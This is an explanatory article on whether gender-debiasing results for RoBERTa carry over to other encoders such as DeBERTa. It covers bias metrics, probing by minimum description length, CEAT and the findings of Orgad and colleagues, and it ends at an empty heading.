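# Do gender-debiasing results carry over from one transformer encoder to another? RoBERTa, DeBERTa and related models

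## Background: encoders, gender bias and debiasing

Gender debiasing means changing a language model, or the data that trains it, so that the model treats women and men more alike. Much of the research concerns encoders. An encoder is a transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) that reads a whole text at once and turns each token, a word or a piece of one, into a vector called its representation. Training an encoder from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually run their debiasing experiment on one that somebody else has trained, such as RoBERTa. Some then repeat the experiment on a second encoder and take agreement between the two as a sign that the finding is general. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, added DeBERTa to a RoBERTa study to check that their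 results did not depend on one model.

### Encoders and fine-tuning

RoBERTa, DeBERTa and related models follow the pattern set by BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took a large body of text from books and the English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels.

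Fine-tuning then uses labelled examples to adapt the encoder to a task. BERT puts a special marker, CLS (for "classification"), in front of every input and computes a vector for it as for any other token. Each token's vector can depend on all the other tokens, so the CLS vector can gather information from the whole text. To predict one of 28 occupations from a biography, one adds a single classification layer on top of the encoder. This layer is a grid of weights with one row per occupation and one column per number in the CLS vector (768 in the smaller of BERT's two main versions). Multiplying the grid by the vector gives 28 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

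The new layer has about 21,500 weights, while the encoder under it has 110 million. Fine-tuning normally adjusts both, but one can also freeze the encoder and train only the layer. The choice matters for debiasing because a layer can stop using gender information that the encoder's vectors still contain. Devlin and colleagues warn that BERT's CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

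Three relatives of BERT recur in the debiasing literature. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and trained it longer on about ten times as much text. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made all the layers share one set of weights and shrank the table of word vectors at the input. Together, these changes cut the base version from 108 million weights to 12 million. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that keeps a word's content and its position in separate vectors.

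A checkpoint is a released set of trained weights. Its pretraining recipe is everything used to produce it except the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The recipe consists of the architecture, data, tokenizer, training objective and length of training. Two encoders with different names usually differ in several of these.

### Bias in Bios and WinoBias

Researchers distinguish extrinsic bias, a difference in how a model treats women and men on a task, from intrinsic bias, which they measure in the model's representations or in the pretrained model's word predictions. Most of the extrinsic measurements relevant here come from two datasets.

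In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opens with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which supplies the occupation label. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the remaining text. The 28 occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers.

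The gender labels also come from the pronouns in the biographies, so everyone in the dataset is labelled as either a woman or a man. De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that this erases people who fit neither label. Orgad and colleagues call the binary treatment of gender a major limitation of their own study, and most work on gender debiasing has the same limitation.

WinoBias tests for gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", the pronoun refers to the physician. Women made up 38% of physicians in the US labour statistics that the dataset relies on, so the sentence is pro-stereotypical with "he" and anti-stereotypical with "she".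 The pronoun's gender doesn't help identify the right answer in either version. A system is biased if it does better on the pro-stereotypical sentences.

The best neural system of the time did much better on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. On the harder of the two sentence types, where only knowledge of the world settles the answer, its F1 scores (an accuracy measure that runs to 100) were 74.9 and 47.7. A gap like this shows that a system is biased, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a system without one may still be biased.

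### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of bias on Bias in Bios is the gap in true positive rate (TPR). The TPR for female surgeons is the share of them that the classifier correctly labels as surgeons, and the TPR gap is the women's rate minus the men's. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier that recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −0.165. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier labelled correctly, so using it for recruiting would worsen the existing imbalance.

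With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and researchers need one number. Take three occupations with 100 women and 100 men each in the test set, and invented results:

| Occupation | Share of women in the training data | Women correctly labelled | Men correctly labelled | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 10% | 60 | 80 | −0.20 |
| Journalist | 50% | 78 | 72 | +0.06 |
| Nurse | 90% | 90 | 80 | +0.10 |

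One summary is the sum of the absolute gaps, here 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. The other is the Pearson correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation, here 0.92. A value near 1 means the classifier favours women in occupations where women are common and men in occupations where men are common.

Debiasing can change one summary without changing the other. Suppose that it halves every gap in the table. The sum drops to 0.18, but the correlation stays at 0.92, because multiplying all the gaps by the same positive number doesn't change it. If debiasing instead produced gaps of +0.09, −0.18 and +0.09, the sum would stay at 0.36 and the correlation would fall to zero.

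This also happens with real models. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found a correlation of about 0.7 on Bias in Bios that did not change significantly from model to model. They instead reported the slope of the fitted line, which does shrink when the gaps shrink. A paper that reports only the correlation may therefore miss a real improvement, and two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model even if neither contains a mistake.

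Orgad and colleagues compute the same kind of gap for false positives and for precision, and add three metrics that compare whole distributions:

- Independence measures how far the predictions for each gender depart from the predictions for everybody, whatever people's true occupations are.
- Separation makes that comparison among people with the same true occupation, for instance between women who are teachers and all teachers.
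- Sufficiency takes everyone whom the classifier labels as a teacher and measures how far the true occupations of the women (or the men) among them differ from those of the whole group.

On all three metrics, zero means no measured bias. The sizes of the three scores are not comparable, because the study uses Kullback–Leibler divergence for independence and separation but Wasserstein distance for sufficiency.

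### Debiasing methods

The simplest methods edit the training data for the task. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a neural network that still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time on scrubbed biographies with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. It relied on words like "husband" and "mother". Orgad and colleagues also scrub "husband" and "wife", so the list of deleted words differs slightly between papers.

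To equalize the number of examples for each gender within an occupation, subsampling discards examples from the more numerous gender, while oversampling repeats examples from the less numerous one.

For coreference, anonymization replaces names with neutral placeholders. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines counterfactual data augmentation as adding a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped, so that a doctor who is "he" in the original is "she" in the copy. Zhao and colleagues combined anonymization and gender swapping with debiased word vectors, which reduced the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences on the harder part of WinoBias from 27.2 points to 2.1. The average score did not change because the system lost about as much on pro-stereotypical sentences as it gained on anti-stereotypical ones, as one would expect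 if it had stopped using the stereotype.

Other methods debias a model through pretraining. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) applies counterfactual augmentation by continuing to pretrain a model on gender-swapped Wikipedia sentences. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, requires no word list. Webster and colleagues did this in BERT and ALBERT, hypothesizing that the interruptions would weaken associations between words, including gendered ones.

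Projection methods leave the encoder's weights alone and edit its vectors. They assume that gender lies along a limited number of directions in the vector space, and they subtract whatever part of each vector points that way. The methods differ in how they find the directions:

- SentenceDebias, from *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), estimates them from sentences that differ only in a gendered word, such as "man" and "woman".
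- INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier used, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, brought a linear classifier on word vectors down from 100% accuracy to 49.3% this way. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.
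- RLACE treats the problem as a game between a gender classifier and a projection that may remove only a fixed number of directions. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, designed it partly because INLP can remove more directions than it needs to.

A later method in this family, *LEACE* (2023), replaces the search with an exact formula. The formula is based on a proof that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vector is the same for every gender label.

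Self-Debias, from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), runs a model on a text twice, the second time after a prefix stating that what follows discriminates against people because of their gender. It then takes the words that the prefix made more likely and lowers their probability in the run without the prefix. This changes only the output, not the model's weights or vectors. Meade and colleagues point out that Self-Debias therefore cannot reduce bias in downstream tasks such as classification, which rules it out for Bias in Bios.

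### What it means for a result to carry over

Suppose a debiasing method lowers some measure of bias on encoder A, and someone then replaces encoder A with encoder B but keeps the same task, data, metric and method. Whether the finding carries over depends on which part of the finding we mean.

A debiasing result from encoder A carries over to encoder B in sign if the method also lowers bias on B, in size if the reduction is about as large, and in statistical significance if the reduction on B is too large to attribute to chance variation between training runs. If the original experiment compared several methods, the result carries over in ranking when they finish in the same order on B. It carries over in explanation if the method works on B for the same reason as on A.

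None of these guarantees the others. Suppose scrubbing lowers the sum of TPR gaps from 2.4 to 1.6 on A and from 2.0 to 1.9 on B (the numbers are again invented). The sign is the same, but the reduction is 0.8 on A and only 0.1 on B. If the sum typically varies by 0.2 between random seeds, a handful of runs on B will probably not show a significant reduction. If subsampling lowers the sum by 1.2 on A and by 0.5 on B, it beats scrubbing on both encoders, so the ranking carries over even though neither effect size does. An effect of the same size on both encoders can also be significant on A but not on B if the experimenter ran A with ten seeds and B with three.

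Explanation is the hardest of the five to check, because the extrinsic numbers can be identical even when the causes differ. Subsampling might narrow the gaps on A because fine-tuning on balanced data removed gender information from the vectors, while on B the vectors might contain as much of it as before and only the classification layer might have changed. Both models would look equally fair, but if somebody froze the encoders and trained new classification layers on the original, unbalanced biographies, much of the bias could return on B and not on A.

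## Measuring extractable gender information on two encoders

To find out how much gender information remains in a debiased encoder's vectors, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the frozen vectors whether each text is about a woman or a man. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information correlated with gender. Comparing two encoders also requires measuring how much more easily gender can be predicted from one encoder's vectors than from the other's.

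### Why probe accuracy misleads

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing, so accuracy, the obvious score, is not enough on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can learn the pairing only by memorizing it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran such a test on ELMo, an encoder older than BERT. A probe on the vectors from ELMo's lowest layer predicted real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and random ones with 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better.

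Untrained networks also give suspiciously high accuracy. When Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% on parts of speech and from 95.0% to 93.5% on named entities, such as people and places.

As a remedy, Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one and prefer probes for which this difference, the selectivity, is large. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity that vectors can't contain information about random labels. A new kind of probe in that study scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although another test there had suggested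 the opposite.

Control tasks are also hard to apply to biographies, because they attach random labels to recurring words and each biography normally occurs only once. WinoBias does have recurring items, since it names only 40 occupations, but a probe could memorize which ones count as female. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by gradually adding occupations to the probe's training data and always testing it on occupations it has not seen.

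### The online code

Voita and Titov's own solution is to measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, that Bob has only the vectors, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors show gender clearly, a few examples are enough to train a probe that guesses the rest, and Alice has little left to send. This approach is called minimum description length probing. The version that most gender studies use, the online code, works as follows:

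1. Split the examples into blocks, small ones first.
2. Send the labels of the first block without any help from the vectors. With two genders this costs one bit per label.
3. Train the probe on all the labels sent so far. Bob can train an identical probe, because he has the same data and random seed.
4. Send the next block using the probe's probabilities. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits: 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, one bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01.
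5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no blocks are left, and add up the bits.

For examples with *K* possible labels, split into blocks *B*₁ to *B*<sub>S</sub> with *n*₁ examples in the first, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{m \in B_j} \log_2 q_j(y_m \mid x_m)$$

where *x* is an example's vector, *y* is its label, and *q*ⱼ is the probability given by the probe trained on all the blocks before *B*ⱼ. Nobody actually transmits anything. The code length is a theoretical quantity, and what each block after the first adds to it is just the probe's ordinary loss on that block.

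This example uses invented results for two encoders on 800 biographies, split into blocks that end at biographies 100, 200, 400 and 800. For simplicity, it assumes that the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Block | Labels | Encoder A: probability | Encoder A: bits | Encoder B: probability | Encoder B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | none | 100 | none | 100 |
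| 2 | 100 | 0.70 | 51 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.80 | 64 | 0.65 | 124 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.90 | 61 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | 800 | | 277 | | 371 |

The two probes end up equally good, but the one on encoder A needs fewer examples to get there. Compression captures this difference in a single score, the uniform code length divided by the online code length. The uniform code uses one bit per label, or 800 bits here, so encoder A scores 800/277 = 2.9, while encoder B scores 2.2. Higher compression means that gender is easier to extract. Some papers print the ratio inverted, including *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025), which still treats higher values as more gender information.

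On the ELMo layer where accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, the random labels took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on that layer. Ranking by accuracy wrongly put the random labels ahead in eight of them, while ranking by code length never did.

Dividing 1 by the compression gives the average number of bits needed to encode a label. Orgad and colleagues report a compression of 4.12, or about 0.24 bits per label, for a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the original biographies. The compression is 8.52 (0.12 bits) with oversampling and 1.70 (0.59 bits) with scrubbing.

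These absolute values may be wrong. Orgad and colleagues used the probing code from *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021). In one of that paper's tasks, which has two equally common labels, an untrained BERT has a compression of 1.4 although the probe is right only 55.8% of the time. A probe whose probabilities match its hit rate needs at least two bits per error on average, which would limit compression to about 1.13. But 1.4 is close to the 1.44 that a useless probe would get if the program computed its loss with natural logarithms and the uniform code with base-2 logarithms. If that is what happened, the three values above are really about 0.35, 0.17 and 0.85 bits, and the order of the debiasing methods does not change. Anyone who repeats the experiment on another encoder with different code should check the base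 of the logarithm first, because a factor of 1.44 could easily be mistaken for a difference between encoders.

Compression can also fall below 1, although Mendelson and Belinkov give 1 as the minimum. This can happen because a probe that is confidently wrong uses more than one bit per label. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 0.83 for an untrained RoBERTa on WinoBias.

### Probe settings that can distort a comparison

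Voita and Titov varied the probe while keeping the encoder the same. A replication does the opposite, and then identical settings can suit one encoder better than the other. Across papers the settings are rarely identical anyway. Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, probed several versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa for gender with an online code, but their study has little else in common with that of Orgad and colleagues:

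| | Orgad and colleagues | Lauscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gender | The person a biography describes | The author of a review or post |
| Vector | CLS | Average over the text's tokens, without special tokens |
| Probe | Linear | Two-layer network |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 32 |
| First block | 2% of the data | 0.1% of the data |
| Score | Compression | Code length (lower means easier to extract) |

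Lauscher and colleagues found that the large RoBERTa encoded writers' gender and age about as well as the large DeBERTa or better, even though DeBERTa's vectors were clearly better for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. This is weak evidence about biographies, where a pronoun usually reveals the person's gender and the probe doesn't have to infer it from writing style. The kind of text made a big difference even within one encoder. On the large RoBERTa, the probe's F1 score was 80.68 for Facebook posts by public figures and 57.32 for those by members of Congress.

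The result also depends on which layer the vector comes from. In most of the models that Lauscher and colleagues tested, the higher layers tended to reveal more about a text's author, but in the base version of DeBERTaV3 (a later DeBERTa) the lower layers often did better. Someone who probes only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that this encoder holds less gender information than others. For a debiasing study, the vector that the classification layer receives is still the one to probe first, since any bias in the prediction has to pass through it. Values for other layers, or for the average over all tokens, are a useful addition.

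Differences in vector scale are easier to overlook. A linear probe multiplies a vector *x* by its weights *w* to get a score. One step of plain gradient descent changes *w* in proportion to the learning rate times *x*, so the score changes in proportion to the learning rate times the squared length of *x*. If encoder B's vectors are twice as long as encoder A's, the same learning rate changes the score four times as much per step. With unlimited training this wouldn't matter, because a linear probe can undo any rescaling. But the online code's result depends on how well the probe learns from little data in limited time, so a difference in scale can show up as a difference in information. Rescaling every dimension to the same mean and variance before probing removes most of the problem. Another option is to tune the learning rate separately for each encoder.

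Width is a problem mainly in the small early blocks. A linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 769 examples on vectors of 768 numbers, and up to 1,025 on vectors of 1,024, unless the vectors are arranged in some special way. The test set of Bias in Bios has at most about 100,000 biographies, so a first block of 0.1% contains at most about 100, which the probe can memorize without learning anything about gender. It is therefore best to compare encoders of the same width, base with base and large with large.

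Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than deeper ones at similar accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that memorization is part of knowing a language and should not be penalized, and that a weak probe is more likely to miss information in the vectors. Gender debiasing gives their argument some support. After INLP, for instance, a nonlinear network could still recover gender where a linear classifier performed at chance. If gender is encoded linearly in encoder A but nonlinearly in encoder B, a linear probe will make B look debiased. Running both kinds of probe on both encoders shows whether this has happened.

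The size of the first block, *n*₁, limits compression. That block always takes one bit per label, so even if the probe predicts every later label perfectly, compression can't exceed the number of examples divided by *n*₁. In the worked example, the limit is 8. Orgad and colleagues end their blocks at 2, 3, 4.4, 6.5, 9.5, 14, 21, 31, 45.7, 67.6 and 100% of the data, which gives a limit of 50. Voita and Titov's blocks start at 0.1% and roughly double each time, which gives a limit of 1,000. The first block makes up more of the code when gender is easier to extract. At a compression of 8.52, it is about a sixth of Orgad and colleagues' code.

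An unbalanced probing set inflates compression. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts in the collection that Lauscher and colleagues drew on. A probe that ignored the vectors and always gave "man" a probability of 0.79 would need only 0.74 bits per label on such data, a compression of 1.35. With biographies, even if the genders are balanced overall, a probe can predict gender from occupation, labelling a nurse as a woman and a surgeon as a man. Orgad and colleagues balance women and men within each occupation.

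Where that would discard too much data, the researcher can instead measure how much a probe gains from occupation alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this type of control. Its probes could have scored well just by recognising a vector's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. With biographies, the researcher would shuffle the gender labels within each occupation. Any remaining compression above 1 would come from occupation or from the overall gender imbalance.

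Orgad and colleagues also cut each biography after 128 tokens, but the number of words that fit in 128 tokens depends on the tokenizer. A 100-word biography fits if the tokenizer produces 1.2 tokens per word, but loses about nine words from the end if it produces 1.4. The encoder with the second tokenizer receives fewer pronouns and fewer clues to the occupation. Cutting every biography after the same number of words, few enough to fit the limit under both tokenizers, gives both encoders the same text.

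### Baselines from untrained networks

Even with these precautions, the raw compression values of two encoders are not directly comparable, because their baselines differ. Researchers measure the baseline by probing a copy of the encoder with random weights. On biographies, compression is 5.61 for an untrained RoBERTa, 10.12 for the pretrained model, and 4.12 for the model fine-tuned to predict occupations, which puts the fine-tuned model below the untrained baseline.

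The likely reason is that the biographies contain words like "she" and "his". Even with random weights, the network turns different words into different vectors and mixes them into the CLS vector. A linear probe can then learn to detect "she", much as it could from a list of the words in the text. Fine-tuning reshapes the CLS vector around occupations and removes some of this information. On WinoBias, where the probe gets the vector of an occupation word, Orgad and colleagues hide the pronouns and test on unseen occupations. The untrained network's vectors then contain no gender information the probe can use, which fits the network's score of 0.83.

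Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count an encoder as biased at a given layer if its compression there exceeds that of an untrained copy by more than some threshold. This definition makes sense for pretrained encoders but not for fine-tuned ones. It would class the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Orgad and colleagues as unbiased, although that model's TPR gaps correlate at 0.76 with the share of women in each occupation. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuned encoders often fell below their random baselines. A better comparison for such models, which they also used, is a network that starts from random weights and goes through the same fine-tuning. It shows what the task alone does to gender information without pretraining.

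A second encoder needs its own baselines, since its tokenizer and architecture affect how much information about a pronoun reaches the CLS vector before any training. If a fine-tuned encoder B had the same compression as fine-tuned RoBERTa, 4.12, but its untrained version had only 2.5, the matching scores would hide the fact that training made gender harder to extract on RoBERTa and easier on B.

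A paper that compares encoders should therefore report, for each one, the raw compression with its spread over random seeds, the baseline under exactly the same probe settings, and the change from the ordinary fine-tuned model to the debiased one. Encoders should be compared on this change, preferably in bits per label rather than compression, because going from a compression of 1 to 2 saves half a bit per label, while going from 10 to 11 saves less than a hundredth. The choice of unit can reverse which debiasing method seems to have the larger effect. In Orgad and colleagues' results, oversampling changes compression by 4.40 and scrubbing by only 2.42, but scrubbing changes the code length by 0.35 bits per label and oversampling by 0.13.

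### CEAT, the rival measure

All of this requires training a classifier. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, object that a probe's result depends partly on the classifier, and they look for measures that don't need one. Orgad and colleagues' second intrinsic measure, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), needs no classifier. It adapts WEAT, an older test for word vectors that compares two sets of target words, such as career words (X) and family words (Y), with two sets of attribute words, such as male names (A) and female names (B).

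For each target word *w*, the test takes the average cosine similarity to the male names and subtracts the average similarity to the female names. Call the result *s*(*w*). The effect size is

$$ES = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

The effect size is positive if career words are closer to male names than family words are. By convention, values above 0.5 are medium and values above 0.8 are large. An encoder gives a word a different vector in every sentence, so CEAT repeats the test with vectors from many sentences and averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to those with less variance. Orgad and colleagues took 10,000 Reddit sentences for each word.

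CEAT was much less sensitive than compression. It did not distinguish the debiased occupation models from the ordinary one. It did distinguish the debiased coreference models from the ordinary one, but all the effect sizes were below 0.5, even though the ordinary model was plainly biased on WinoBias. Orgad and colleagues suggest that compression did better because they measured it on the task's own texts, whereas CEAT used unrelated Reddit comments. They add that a name or a word like "lady" reflects class and culture as well as gender.

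Dividing by the standard deviation gives an effect size without units, which helps when comparing encoders, but it also means that the effect size would stay the same if debiasing halved every *s*(*w*). The result also depends on the choice of words. Orgad and colleagues used the career and family words because no other set in the test detected bias in the pretrained RoBERTa. A different encoder might show its bias on a different set, and testing it only on RoBERTa's set would then make it look less biased than it is. A replication should therefore run all the sets on both encoders.

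### Information present and information used

A more basic objection to every intrinsic measure is that a model may not use the gender information that a probe finds in its vectors. Orgad and colleagues showed this by freezing the pretrained RoBERTa, so that its vectors could not change, and training only the classification layer. The correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women was 0.84 with the original biographies and 0.16 with subsampled ones. Gender was equally easy to extract in both cases, but only the first model made much use of it.

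A model's answers can become less biased while the information behind the bias becomes easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, which tend to answer yes whenever the two sentences share their words. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT got 38.9% of the misleading examples right, and the compression of the overlap information in its vectors, which is higher when the information is easier to extract, was 3.2. One debiased version got 74.0% right, with a compression of 4.9. Word overlap is not a social bias, and Orgad and colleagues found that gender debiasing sometimes raises compression and sometimes lowers it. Still, the result shows that a high compression does not prove that a model is biased.

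Extractable information matters because somebody may use it later. To test for this, Orgad and colleagues freeze the debiased encoder, replace its classification layer with a new one trained on the original, unbalanced data, and measure the extrinsic bias again. If much of the bias returns, the debiasing was superficial, largely confined to the old layer. On biographies, the least bias returned after scrubbing, which had also left the lowest compression. For models debiased by subsampling, retraining raised the correlation for TPR gaps from 0.32 back to 0.70.

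Because the new layer learns from biased data, some bias would appear with almost any encoder. The right comparison is the ordinary fine-tuned model with its own layer retrained the same way, and that model's correlation was 0.78.

The retraining test shows what an ordinary classification layer can do with the vectors when gender helps predict the labels in its training data. This is the situation of someone who downloads a "debiased" encoder and trains it on their own data. The test does not show whether the original debiased model was using gender. It is useful for comparing two encoders because its result, a TPR gap or a similar error rate, means the same thing on RoBERTa as on DeBERTa, whatever the width of their vectors or the compression of their untrained copies.

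## The RoBERTa result that is to be carried over

Orgad and colleagues studied how debiasing an encoder through its training data changes it internally. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on original and debiased versions of the same dataset, measured extrinsic bias and compression in each resulting model, and then ran the retraining test. They did this for occupation prediction and coreference resolution, with ten random seeds for each version of the data.

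For occupations, the seed also determines how the biographies are split into training, validation and test sets, so the variation between runs reflects differences in test sets as well as in training. Every test set had as many women as men in each occupation. For the retraining test, Orgad and colleagues trained ten new classification layers on each of the ten encoders from each strategy.

### Occupation prediction

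In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the models with their own classification layers, and the second from the same encoders with retrained classification layers.

| Training data | Compression | Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | Sum of TPR gaps | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 9.45 → 9.70 |
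| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 | 0.31 → 0.33 | 8.32 → 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 1.22 → 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 4.93 → 5.24 |

These values come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The summary table in the main text gives different values for separation and sufficiency after retraining, and is probably wrong. It lists a sufficiency of 1.32 for subsampling, which would mean that almost none of that bias came back, and a separation of 2.56 for scrubbing, nearly eight times the next largest value in the column.

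Subsampling had by far the largest effect on the predictions, and it did not lower accuracy. But compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, a change too small to distinguish from chance, so gender was about as easy to extract as before. Most of the bias returned after the layer was replaced with a new one.

Scrubbing improved the predictions less than subsampling did before retraining, but its effect lasted. Compared with the ordinary model at the same stage, subsampling lowered the sum of TPR gaps by 0.79 before retraining and by 0.32 after it, so about 40% of the improvement remained. Subsampling kept only 16% of its effect on sufficiency. On the same comparison, scrubbing lowered the sum of TPR gaps by 0.37 before retraining and by 0.49 after it, and it kept 99% of its effect on sufficiency.

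This is why subsampling counts as superficial debiasing and scrubbing doesn't. The correlation alone doesn't show the difference, because the two strategies end up at 0.70 and 0.71. Scrubbing had barely lowered the correlation, so retraining had little to restore. On the other eight extrinsic metrics, the scrubbed encoders were less biased after retraining than the subsampled ones.

In a subsampled dataset, knowing that someone is a woman doesn't help to predict whether she is a nurse, so using gender doesn't improve the classification layer's predictions, even if the encoder supplies it. It does improve them on the original biographies, where gender and occupation are correlated.

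Oversampling balances the data too, but it lowered the sum of TPR gaps only slightly, and it doubled compression. After retraining, the oversampled encoders were more biased than the ordinary ones on six of the nine metrics. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating the same few biographies may lead the model to learn correlations with gender.

### Why gender survives scrubbing

Even after scrubbing, a probe identified gender correctly 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% with the original data. To find out where the remaining information came from, Orgad and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the words in the scrubbed biographies. They deleted the ten words with the largest weights for each gender, retrained the regression and repeated the process.

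The words that pointed to women included "children", "family" and "nurse", and those that pointed to men included "computer", "software" and "sports". Many of these are clues to the occupation. But the wording still differed among nurses alone, where "midwife" and "faculty" pointed to women and "emergency" and "forces" to men. "Husband" tops the women's list both times, although scrubbing was meant to delete it, so some of the leftover gender information may come from incomplete scrubbing.

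Scrubbing also leaves the link between gender and occupation in the data. If most nurses in the training set are women, a model can still predict occupation better by using whatever clues to gender remain. That would explain why subsampling makes the predictions fairer even though it removes much less gender information.

This residue is probably not peculiar to RoBERTa. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, predicted gender from synthetic CVs using nine text embedding models. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 76.8% after scrubbing. Across all nine models it ended up between 74.5% and 80.2%. The lowest value belongs to fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector regardless of context, so most of the surviving information seems to lie in the choice of words. One would expect scrubbing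 to leave a similar residue on another encoder. (These accuracies are not comparable with the 68.8%, because the classifier was nonlinear and also received structured data from the CVs.)

When repeating the RoBERTa experiment, it matters which text the scrubbed model reads while being probed. If that text is scrubbed too, low compression may show only that the input lacks pronouns, not that the encoder has learned to ignore them. The paper's description of the 68.8% doesn't make clear which text was used, so a replication should probe every model on the same unscrubbed biographies.

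The other is the base of the logarithm in the probing code, which already looked doubtful. The reported compression is 1.70, but a probe that is wrong 31.2% of the time, and whose probabilities match its accuracy, can't reach a compression above 1.60.

### Coreference resolution

For the second task, Orgad and colleagues put RoBERTa inside a coreference system, trained the system on the OntoNotes 5.0 corpus and tested it on WinoBias. The main measure of bias is the F1 score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. The retraining test used five new layers per encoder.

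| Training data | Compression | F1 difference | Sum of TPR gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 4.6 |
| Anonymized | 2.07 | 7.3 → 7.4 | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 2.3 → 3.7 | 2.0 → 2.6 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 2.2 |

Counterfactual augmentation lowered both compression and bias, and it slightly improved the system's ordinary coreference score. About 55% of the reduction in the F1 difference survived retraining with augmentation alone, and 76% survived with augmentation and anonymization combined. Compression did not predict the combination's advantage, since it was slightly higher for the combination. With subsampling, 40% or less of the reduction survived, which also suggests that debiasing can be more or less superficial.

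Anonymization alone had no significant effect on the F1 difference but significantly raised compression. After retraining, the anonymized models were significantly more biased than the ordinary ones (7.4 against 6.1), so the original predictions alone would have made anonymization look harmless.

### How closely compression tracks bias

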